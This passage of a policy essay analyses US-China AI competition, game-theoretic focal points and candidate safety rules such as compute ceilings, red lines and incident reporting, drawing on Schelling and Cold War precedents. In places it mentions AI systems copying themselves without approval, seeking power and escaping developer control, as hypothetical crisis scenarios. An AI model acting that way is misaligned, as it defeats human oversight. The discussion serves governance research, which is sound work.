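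A government focused on a rival may militarise AI, take less care and share less. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite work by Nathan Sears, who found that great powers tend to put their own power ahead of humanity's survival when national security dominates the debate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend managing AI as a risk within ordinary politics, but accept that this requires trust between states, which security pressure reduces.

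#### Who decides

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race has allowed AI companies and AI safety organisations to decide how much risk the public should accept. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people per year and a design target a thousand times lower. He thought experts should measure the risks and let democratic institutions decide which are acceptable. The United States set public safety limits for nuclear power during its arms race with the Soviet Union, so having a rival doesn't make such limits impossible. But Khlaaf and West regard existential risk from AI as speculative, so they would probably reject the main reason others give for pacing.

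Diplomatic language changed as well. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, noted that the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity didn't contain the word "safety". Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and a NATO plan described the need to "win the technology adoption race". Kraus lists competition with China as one of several causes, along with industry lobbying, the Trump administration's dislike of regulation, and evidence that AI was profitable. The article dates from August 2025, more than a year before six companies signed their safety accord with President Trump, so it is better evidence of how quickly a shared vocabulary can disappear than of current policy.

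The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government had refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Other developers can now see that setting a limit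 on their own may lead to a similar designation as well as lost customers, which gives them less reason to hold back first.

#### What rivals may share

Companies and governments also become less willing to share technology when they fear that a rival will use it against them. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks. The two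 governments therefore disagree about whether distillation is theft, and American companies have a new reason not to give Chinese researchers access to their best models, even for safety work.

In October, China proposed export controls to protect its own AI technology. They cover 23 technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Until the draft is final, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Each government can describe its own measures as defensive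 and reasonably see the other's as an attempt to gain an advantage, which is a milder form of the security dilemma than an arms race.

### When racing becomes the focal point

Mutual racing is also an equilibrium of an assurance game, so it can become a focal point too. The slogan "We must beat China" suits this role because it is short, widely known and names a single rival. Competing proposals for restraint, by contrast, differ on what to limit, for how long and who would check.

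Governments in a race can overlook the option of mutual restraint. In 1903, a British army officer wrote a memo comparing what would happen if Britain alone, Russia alone, or both built a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry about a similar process in Washington. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. In September 2026, President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues argue that such a race could end in an American defeat, a war with China, or humans losing control of superintelligent systems. They doubt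 that China has joined the race, at least judging by its public words and actions. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence.

The story of a race could still come true. If American officials expect China to race, they have a reason to race themselves. Chinese officials who see this have a reason to respond, and their response will seem to prove the Americans right. This can happen without anyone lying, though Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies that would benefit from one. They also point out that the United States doesn't consistently act as if it were racing, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The expectation of a race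 may therefore not be fixed yet.

Other writers reply that the rivalry is real and that ignoring it would be dangerous. The political scientist Graham Allison expects AI to be at the forefront of the fiercest rivalry in history between a rising and an established power, and believes the United States can win. Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would make safety easier, because the leader could give up part of that lead to spend more time on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He argued that the lead would also let the United States negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength.

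Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not go to war to prevent American dominance, and that a leading United States would actually spend its lead on safety. Both objections are fair, but the evidence they give about China has a weakness. A government secretly racing for superintelligence would have good reason to sound uninterested, as the very tough governments do in Baliga and Sjöström's model. China's public restraint should make a secret race seem somewhat less likely, but it can't rule one out.

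The two sides of this debate are partly answering different questions. China and the United States clearly compete over chips, markets and military uses of AI, and the disputes over distillation and exports are part of that competition. This would be true even if neither country were racing to superintelligence. Even clear evidence of such a race wouldn't show that either country wants one, since governments in an assurance game also race when they expect their rivals to. The important question is what each country would do if it believed the other would hold back.

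Some cooperation may still be possible. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so Rendall and colleagues think rivals have a reason to share alignment methods even while competing. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

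## Which AI safety rules could serve as focal points

Rivals who fear each other need a rule that each can recognise, and expect the other to keep, without long negotiation. Schelling found one in the Second World War, when European armies had poison gas but didn't use it against each other, under a largely unspoken agreement. They might have adopted a partial limit, such as gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side or only after a warning. Schelling thought that many partial limits might have been more even-handed than a complete ban. But each would have raised questions about how much gas, where and in what circumstances. "No gas" avoided those questions, which enemies who could hardly talk had no way to settle.

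Schelling extended the argument to nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length. If a country may use ten nuclear weapons, there is no obvious reason it may not use eleven. Similarly, a haggler who has demanded 60% can drop to 50% and stand firm there, but one who drops to 49% looks likely to keep conceding.

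Schelling's examples suggest five tests for an AI rule:

- It should be simple to state. Enemies who bargain mainly through their actions have "little room for fine print".
- It should differ from the alternatives in kind, and not only in degree. An army can halt at a river without seeming ready to retreat further, but a line in an open field gives it no such stopping place.
- Rivals should be able to see whether the other side is keeping it. In the Korean War, Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched down at North Korean airstrips on their way to bomb American targets, because the unwritten rules required raids to start in North Korea.
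- It should cost each side about the same. Schelling was less strict about this, since a rule that favours one side may be the only one available. But unequal payoffs weakened many of the focal points in the laboratory experiments.
- It should be hard to erode by small steps.

The history of nuclear weapons shows why the last of these tests matters. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to "break down this false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons in 1953. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional ones, so the size of the explosion no longer separated the two. The distinction survived because people kept believing in it and resisted exceptions that looked harmless. They objected to the neutron bomb, which kills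 with radiation and does less damage to buildings, and to nuclear explosions for digging canals. Either would have made nuclear explosions seem more ordinary. In 1964, President Johnson could point to 19 years without nuclear use as a reason to continue, but no limit on advanced AI has a comparable record.

### A ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose slogan is "Shut it all down", has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. A complete ban is as simple to state as "no gas", and nobody has to justify a particular number.

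It is hard to define what a ban on superintelligence would cover. Soldiers knew what poison gas was, but nobody has built superintelligence, and systems may approach it gradually. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, describes it as "smarter than humans across the board", which leaves open how much smarter and who would judge. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports a similar worry from a meeting of 76 experts in December 2025. Participants noted that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement would be contentious.

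American policy has since made the word less useful. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "Super Intelligence" as everything the term "artificial intelligence" covers. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that if every AI system is already superintelligent, the word can't mark the point at which closer checks should begin. A treaty could define the word itself, but negotiators would then have to agree on the details that the slogan had let them avoid.

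A rival couldn't detect a violation of a limit on model capabilities in time. Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and MIRI warns that the model may be impossible to contain by then. MIRI's draft agreement therefore limits the computing power used for training.

### Which number should limit computing power?

Developers can estimate how many arithmetic operations a training run will take before they start it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the limits MIRI chose. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to declare the run, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. They could use up to 10^23 operations for additional training of a finished model. People could keep using existing models, including those that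 exceed these limits.

Other laws and proposals use different numbers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed several, including treaty proposals by Tolga Bilge and by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. The last column of the table shows how long each run would take on 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed MIRI assumes for Nvidia's H100.

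| Operations | Source of the threshold | Effect of crossing it | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | International regulation | 17 minutes |
| 10^22 | MIRI's agreement | Approval and monitoring | 3 hours |
| 10^23 | Bilge's treaty | Only a joint international laboratory may proceed | 28 hours |
| 10^24 | MIRI's agreement | Prohibition | 12 days |
| 10^25 | The EU's AI Act | The model counts as posing systemic risk | 4 months |
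| 10^26 | President Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 1047 | Reporting or safety duties | 3 years |

Biden's order is no longer in force and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the state's later law, SB 53, uses 10^26 too.

Round numbers help a little with coordination. Schelling noticed that when governments divided the costs of a post-war relief agency, they settled on 1% of national product, the roundest figure available. Governments would likewise propose a ceiling of 10^24 operations rather than 3.7 × 10^24. But the table still has six powers of ten that differ only in size, and two governments choosing among them at random would match one time in six. MIRI says that it isn't tied to its own thresholds and that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence.

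Governments that chose different limits would not be equally restrained. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a tenfold difference between limits equals about 2.1 years of progress. A government that stopped at 10^24 while its rival stopped at 10^25 would accept a handicap of roughly that size, and under security pressure it might well refuse.

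The same progress weakens any fixed ceiling. After 2.1 years, a run of 10^24 operations would produce what once took 10^25, and after 4.2 years, what once took 10^26. To keep the permitted capability constant, the ceiling would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two, and neither is a round number. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to review the threshold, while other researchers suggest revising it every couple of months. Each revision would reopen the argument about where to set it. MIRI would instead restrict research on better algorithms and let large runs use only methods that predate the agreement. That could keep the number fixed, but it relies on a second rule that is much harder for outsiders to check.

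The best argument for limiting computing power is that large training runs are visible. A run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips takes as long as one of 10^24 on 1,000, but is far more noticeable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that rules for frontier development can be open to verification and independent audit. A lower ceiling gives more protection against dangerous models but is harder to monitor. MIRI would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. It admits this probably can't be done reliably, although such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 operations.

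MIRI's ceiling would restrict developers in both countries, since both have already trained models above it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. But each country would keep its existing models, so whichever had the better ones would keep its lead.

A law could make one of these numbers a focal point, just as a parallel of latitude became a stopping place in Korea. Schelling wrote that such lines are arbitrary but "they are on everybody's map". The EU's 10^25 is a good candidate because companies that sell models in Europe already have to track it. At present, though, crossing it brings extra duties and developers do so openly, so everyone learns to expect more crossings. For 10^25 to become a focal point for restraint, a government would have to require permission to exceed it, and a rival government would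 have to adopt the same figure. A permission threshold could also last longer than a ban, because regulators could tighten the conditions as algorithms improved without changing the number.

### Red lines on use and behaviour

American and Chinese scientists have proposed red lines together. In 2023, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for "clear red lines" and said developers should immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) lists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University among the major signatories to the dialogues, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

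In September 2025, a larger appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its signatories include more than 300 prominent people, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer, and more than 90 organisations, including the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The campaign has made it widely known that people on both sides want red lines, but it deliberately doesn't endorse any specific ones. The experts who met in December 2025 discussed red lines in seven areas, from the manipulation of children to military escalation, without reaching full consensus. A government that expects its rival to accept some red lines therefore still has to guess which ones.

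In mid-November, Donald Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Four days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments another year to develop a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). That deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

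The proposals differ in what they restrict. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, separates red lines on use from red lines on behaviour. A red line on use forbids people from doing something with AI, such as watching everyone in a public square. A red line on behaviour requires developers to build systems that will not do the forbidden thing even when a user asks.

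Self-copying without human approval is much easier to define than "power-seeking", because a system that asks for more computing power may simply be trying to finish its task. The article concludes that even with a perfect definition, developers of current language models probably can't prove that their systems will stay within a red line, since they don't fully understand how the models work and users keep finding ways around safeguards. A foreign government trying to check compliance would have less information than the developer.

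Red lines are also open to exceptions. Participants in the December meeting expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. Dulles similarly looked for occasions when nuclear weapons would seem acceptable.

### Human control of nuclear launch

The United States and China already share one red line. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is short, and a person making the decision differs in kind, not just in degree, from a machine making it. The commitment also burdens both sides about equally.

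Neither side can see inside the other's command system, so violations of the statement would be hard to detect. This matters less than it would for a limit on training, because each government has its own reason to keep the rule: a faulty system could start a war that its owner didn't want, whatever the rival's system was doing. A government would be more tempted to cheat if it feared that a first strike could kill its leaders before they responded.

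The rule could also erode without anyone openly breaking it. An AI system might sort warning data, recommend a response, and leave an officer a few seconds to approve it. A human would still formally make the decision. The wording in the *Global Call*, which also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", would close part of this gap but require agreement on which decisions are critical.

The campaign describes the principle as "already agreed upon by the US and China". It is a political statement by two presidents, one of whom has left office. It isn't a treaty and has no inspectors, so its standing depends on whether later leaders choose to uphold it. It also doesn't slow AI development. It is mainly useful for wider coordination as a precedent, because it shows that the two governments can state the same limit.

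### Testing and incident reports

"No release without a test" sounds like an all-or-none rule, and it has powerful supporters. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a discussion of whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. A month earlier, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. But the declaration's commitment to testing is conditional, because developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

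Rivals can see whether a company has released a model, but not how thoroughly anyone tested it, and the science of testing is little help. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score considerably, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has said tests can't certify a system as safe. They describe a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to start from results that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make biological weapons. A dramatic result from such a trial would be more salient than a benchmark score. A rule about release would be easier to check, but it would miss models that companies use only internally, and Bello observes that the most capable models are often unreleased.

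Incident reporting is a less demanding rule. The Paris signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and Guterres wants countries to be more open about near misses. A rule to report serious incidents is simple, but seriousness is a matter of degree. And when a government reports nothing, its rivals can't tell whether it has had no accidents or is hiding them.

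A government that reports alone may lose some secrets and prestige, but far less than one that stops training alone, so it needs less confidence that its rival will do the same. Suppose a government loses 0.2 by reporting while its rival hides, compared with both hiding, and gains 1 by reporting rather than hiding when its rival reports. Reporting is then the better choice if the government believes the chance that its rival will report is above 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. This holds only if the government prefers mutual reporting to receiving its rival's reports while hiding its own. Otherwise, reporting is a prisoner's dilemma, though one that repeats often enough for each side to respond by withholding its own reports if the other stops reporting.

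### A single international developer

A limit of one organisation is nearly as distinctive as a limit of zero. The 2024 forum post *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* proposes "Only One Org", under which governments would allow a single organisation to do research on artificial general intelligence and ban it everywhere else. Bilge's treaty would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, and other researchers have proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC).

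The post argues that this idea would spread more easily than a shutdown because researchers could keep their careers, governments could still expect benefits, and each country that joined would give the others another reason to join. The United States might see it differently, since it would be giving up the largest lead. Governments would also have to agree on where the laboratory was, who ran it, who received its discoveries, and what everyone else could still do. Even with a single developer, they would have to choose a number for the computing limit on everyone else. Bilge reserves runs above 10^23 operations for the joint laboratory, while Miotti and Wasil would set the line for MAGIC at 10^24.

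Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that such an organisation would stop even if it found evidence that the work was too dangerous. The pseudonymous mesaoptimizer, who wrote the post, accepts that large organisations tend to get used to warning signs, but replies that campaigners would have far fewer people to persuade.

The next table applies the five tests to all seven candidates. The ratings are rough judgements.

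| Rule | Simple | Different in kind | Visible to rivals | Similar in cost | Hard to erode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes | Only with an agreed definition | No | No | Partly |
| Training-compute ceiling | Once there is a number | No | Yes, for large runs | Partly | No |
| Red lines on use or behaviour | Some are | Some are | Rarely | Mostly | No |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
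| Testing before release | Yes | Partly | Release only | Partly | No |
| Incident notification | Yes | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Single international developer | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

No candidate rule meets every criterion. The rules that are easiest to state tend to be hard to check, and a compute threshold, which is the easiest to check, depends on an arbitrary number. Combining a compute threshold with a simple prohibition might work better, because the public could understand the agreement's purpose from the prohibition and inspectors would know from the threshold what to look for.

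### Do the details spoil a focal point?

Mesaoptimizer would probably object to that pairing. The post argues that ideas change as they spread and that a large group can share only about five words. People can reconstruct "Shut it all down" from a garbled version, but not "Shut it all down if we see evidence of unprompted deception and power-seeking", because each condition is a free variable that people can adjust to suit themselves. A company could support the rule and then lobby for a definition of deception that its own models never meet. A compute ceiling has the same weakness until its number becomes a "Schelling number".

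A commenter disagreed with the post about the order, arguing that a set of ideas usually spreads first, because it suits a particular group and is easy to remember, and that people then start coordinating around it without much reflection. If so, nobody can design a focal point and expect rivals to adopt it.

History gives some support to both. Nobody designed the belief that nuclear weapons are different from other weapons, and Dulles couldn't remove it by declaring it false. But the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war long before 1939. Drafting a rule can make it available without making anyone want to follow it. Schelling thought the protocol gave armies an agreement they could keep if they wanted to, but he didn't think it explained why they refrained from using gas.

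"Human control" may be the kind of idea the commenter had in mind. It appeared in the Biden-Xi statement. In September 2026, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and in November, participants at a summit in Barbados urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The phrase has spread without a precise definition, and governments that use it may mean quite different amounts of control.

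The post's own examples of focal points suggest that definite content isn't always necessary. One is "effective accelerationism", a loose pro-technology movement whose supporters share more of a mood than a policy. A mood can be enough to rally supporters, who don't need to check whether the others are complying. Rivals who have agreed to hold back do need to check, so unspecified details are a much greater problem for a treaty than for a movement.

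### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

A rule can be easy to agree on but poor at preventing a catastrophe. A compute ceiling might forbid a large, harmless medical model while allowing a smaller, more dangerous one with better training data. Schelling saw that bright lines could be wasteful. In the 1970s, American experts unanimously dismissed a plan to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground, and he never heard anyone argue the case. They gave up a possible energy source to preserve the bright line.

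How much waste is tolerable depends on the payoffs. In the earlier assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, each side needed to be two-thirds sure that the other would show restraint. Suppose a cruder rule destroys some useful research and reduces the payoff from joint restraint from 4 to 3.5. The threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 80%, so the rule is worth the lost research only if its simplicity makes each side at least that confident. If the crude rule reduced the payoff to 2.8, each side would do better by racing while the other held back, which yields 3. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and making the rule clearer would not make it hold.

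MIRI tries to limit the waste by inviting exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Each exemption makes the rule more reasonable but gives a suspicious rival another place to look for cheating. Complicated rules can still work if the parties settle the details early enough. During the Second World War, enemies largely followed a Red Cross code that specified how to treat prisoners, declare a city open and mark the roof of a hospital. The code already existed when the war began, and they couldn't have negotiated those details while fighting.

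## Preparing agreement before a crisis

Some advocates of AI agreements want to follow the Red Cross code's example and draft rules now, so that rivals could adopt them after a serious AI accident or attack. They expect a crisis to make governments more willing to cooperate, but it can also make them more afraid of each other.

### What a crisis does to the payoffs

Suppose two governments are in the earlier assurance game, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and an accident convinces them that a race is more dangerous than they thought. Every payoff except the 4 for joint restraint falls by 1, and the belief threshold falls from two thirds to one half. But the governments may also learn from the accident what AI can do as a weapon. If that lowers the payoff for holding back alone by a further 3, the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 71%, and agreement is harder than it was before the accident.

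*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), political scientist John Kingdon's study of American health and transport policy, helps explain why preparing proposals before a crisis can work. Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that catch officials' attention, proposals that specialists have been working on, and politics, such as elections and changes in the public mood. A policy window is a short period when the three come together and change becomes possible. A crisis can open one by making a problem hard to ignore. Specialists rarely have time to invent a solution then, so they promote one they already have. The window closes when attention moves on, when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or when nobody has a workable proposal.

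Blame, haste and secrecy can prevent agreement in a crisis. A government whose own system failed may hide the facts, and a rival that can't get the facts may suspect an attack. Officials with only hours to respond will probably use whatever plans they have, which may be military ones. But haste also helps a focal point, because people with no time to compare ten proposals will look for the one they expect everyone else to know.

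### Experts in rival countries

Two rival governments are more likely to have the same proposal ready if specialists from both countries have worked on it together. In 1992, Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. Haas expected governments to consult these experts when a problem was so unfamiliar that the governments were unsure of their own interests.

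Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in the same year. Around 1960, a group of American strategists and scientists, including Schelling, argued that enemies could cooperate to avoid a war that neither wanted. Some of them advised or joined the Kennedy administration. Their ideas also reached Soviet scientists, partly through the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both sides met privately. Adler argued that this shared understanding helped make possible the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

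The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have called for red lines on AI, are the beginnings of such a community. According to Chatham House, such exchanges have built some consensus despite national differences. It is less clear that any of the participants could advise a president or general secretary during an emergency, as some of the strategists Adler studied could.

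### After the Cuban missile crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. Khrushchev later announced on the radio that he would withdraw the missiles, because ordinary diplomatic channels were too slow. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline.

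Earlier in 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had each proposed better communications between heads of government, but as part of sweeping disarmament plans that the other wouldn't accept. In December, the United States suggested taking up such measures separately. A hotline was cheap, didn't require either side to give up weapons, and required little trust, since a government could ignore any message it didn't believe.

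The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was harder to negotiate. Negotiators had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, but underground tests can resemble earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev offered up to three inspections a year. The Americans had asked for eight to ten and later came down to seven. No number between three and seven stood out, and the talks stalled.

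The two sides then returned to a draft that Britain and the United States had proposed two months before the crisis and the Soviet Union had rejected in 1962. It allowed underground tests but banned those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. The draft distinguished tests by kind and needed no inspection quota. In July 1963, Khrushchev accepted the principle, and negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

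Besides the crisis, public worry about radioactive fallout and Moscow's quarrel with Beijing helped bring about the treaty. It left both sides free to keep testing underground, which they did for decades, and France and China refused to sign. The treaty is good evidence that an old draft can become acceptable after a crisis, but weaker evidence that a crisis will persuade rivals to give up something they badly want.

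### Chernobyl and the earlier guidelines

When the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Two IAEA officials, Flakus and Johnson, note that governments adopted two conventions within five months, one requiring early notification of accidents that might spread radiation across borders and the other covering emergency assistance. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the first was adopted at a special session held from 24 to 26 September.

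The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already worked on both subjects. According to a note in its *Conventions on Nuclear Accidents* (2017), a reprint of the treaties, the agency had developed two sets of guidelines in 1983 and 1984, one on mutual assistance and the other on which events to report and how to exchange information. The agency's published drafting record includes both sets alongside the working drafts of 1986, so the negotiators probably had them at hand, though this doesn't show how much of the text they borrowed.

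The guidelines had not made Moscow speak up in April, so the preparation mattered only once the accident had made silence embarrassing. Even then, governments agreed only to report accidents, not to close reactors. The binding duty to report did not cover nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers declared they would voluntarily apply the convention to all their nuclear activities. An AI treaty negotiated in a hurry might well also leave out military laboratories.

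### Why some crises produce little

Chatham House examined three other crises to find out why some lead to agreement. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules on bank capital and the creation of the Financial Stability Board. All major economies suffered at once, officials broadly understood how the panic was spreading, and central banks already had the staff and powers to respond. Poorer countries suffered too but had little influence on the new rules.

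WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. Chatham House credits the attack with helping to clarify that hospitals are off limits to state hackers. However, governments had begun developing such norms at the United Nations by 2015, so the attack mainly drew attention to an existing rule.

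During COVID-19, governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and followed very different national policies, even though the scale of the pandemic gave them strong reason to cooperate. The official death toll is above 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization could advise governments but not compel them. Its members later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but Chatham House finds that the agreement's guidance on sharing vaccines and financing preparedness is either missing or non-binding.

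From these cases, Chatham House identifies four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

- People must see the event as a shared threat and not as one country's failure.
- Somebody must have the authority to act quickly, and others must accept that authority.
- Laws, forums or emergency procedures must already exist.
- The main parties' incentives must stay aligned long enough for the reforms to last.

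Three cases chosen for their variety can't show which factor matters most. COVID-19 suggests that preparation is not enough, because governments had prepared for a pandemic. The International Health Regulations, for example, already set deadlines for reporting dangerous outbreaks. Trust in the experts and a sense of shared danger were missing. They could easily be missing after an AI accident too, particularly if it damaged only one rival and the other saw a chance to get ahead.

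### Treaty texts, triggers and back channels

Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a precedent for drafting treaties before a crisis. An American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, was ready years before governments agreed on the amendment in 2016.

A draft AI treaty should set out the main obligations and wording in advance, but in separate modules, so that negotiators could use the part on biological weapons, for example, without the part on financial markets. It should also rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Crossing a red line defined in the treaty would trigger a procedure agreed beforehand, such as reporting a threat, so governments would not have to decide during the emergency whether the event was serious enough to act on.

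Chatham House wants governments to agree on a draft's central obligations and, in general terms, on compliance, while leaving difficult questions about enforcement and sovereignty until later. But those questions are why the United States and China have no treaty now. According to Chatham House, China can't accept outsiders inspecting its confidential model weights. A crisis might change that, but governments would still be unprepared to settle the question if the draft had left it out.

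Other proposals need less agreement. Officials could set up emergency back channels between governments, modelled on the hotline. National AI safety institutes could receive formal crisis roles and send joint response teams, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. Governments could investigate incidents jointly, which would make them less likely to blame each other. Countries such as Singapore or Switzerland could provide neutral places to meet. Companies could build in ways to shut a model down quickly. Officials could also rehearse with simulated crises, from which each side would learn something about how the other was likely to react.

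### Telling others what you would do

Leading AI developers have published safety policies that require them, for example, to add safeguards to a model or withhold it if it reaches a certain capability. In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that these policies focus on preventing harm and contain little about what developers, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed. In a crisis, they would be discussing this for the first time or acting without knowing how the others made decisions.

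The paper cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough to avoid a shared disaster. When players were uncertain about the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha argues that each player expected the others to contribute less and therefore contributed less too. AI developers likewise don't know how capable a model has to be before it is too dangerous, but they could at least tell each other how they would respond to particular warning signs.

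Nuclear safety, public health and the protection of infrastructure offer three kinds of help:

- Under a precommitment, the parties promise in advance to notify each other and coordinate.
- Shared protocols give them common procedures and terms. The IAEA, for example, has a standard way of classifying incidents, so nobody has to argue during an accident about what the words mean.
- Standing venues are places where the same people meet regularly. In the United States, designated agencies do this for each critical industry.

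Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible crises, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and add new scenarios based on drills and real incidents. The scenarios could be public while access to the plans was restricted to the parties involved.

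To discourage empty promises, a company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. In the original assurance game, a bond worth b reduces both payoffs from racing by b, so the belief threshold falls from two thirds to (2 − b)/3. A bond of 0.5 lowers it to one half, and a bond of 1 to one third. This could work among companies in one country, but no authority could collect a bond from Washington or Beijing.

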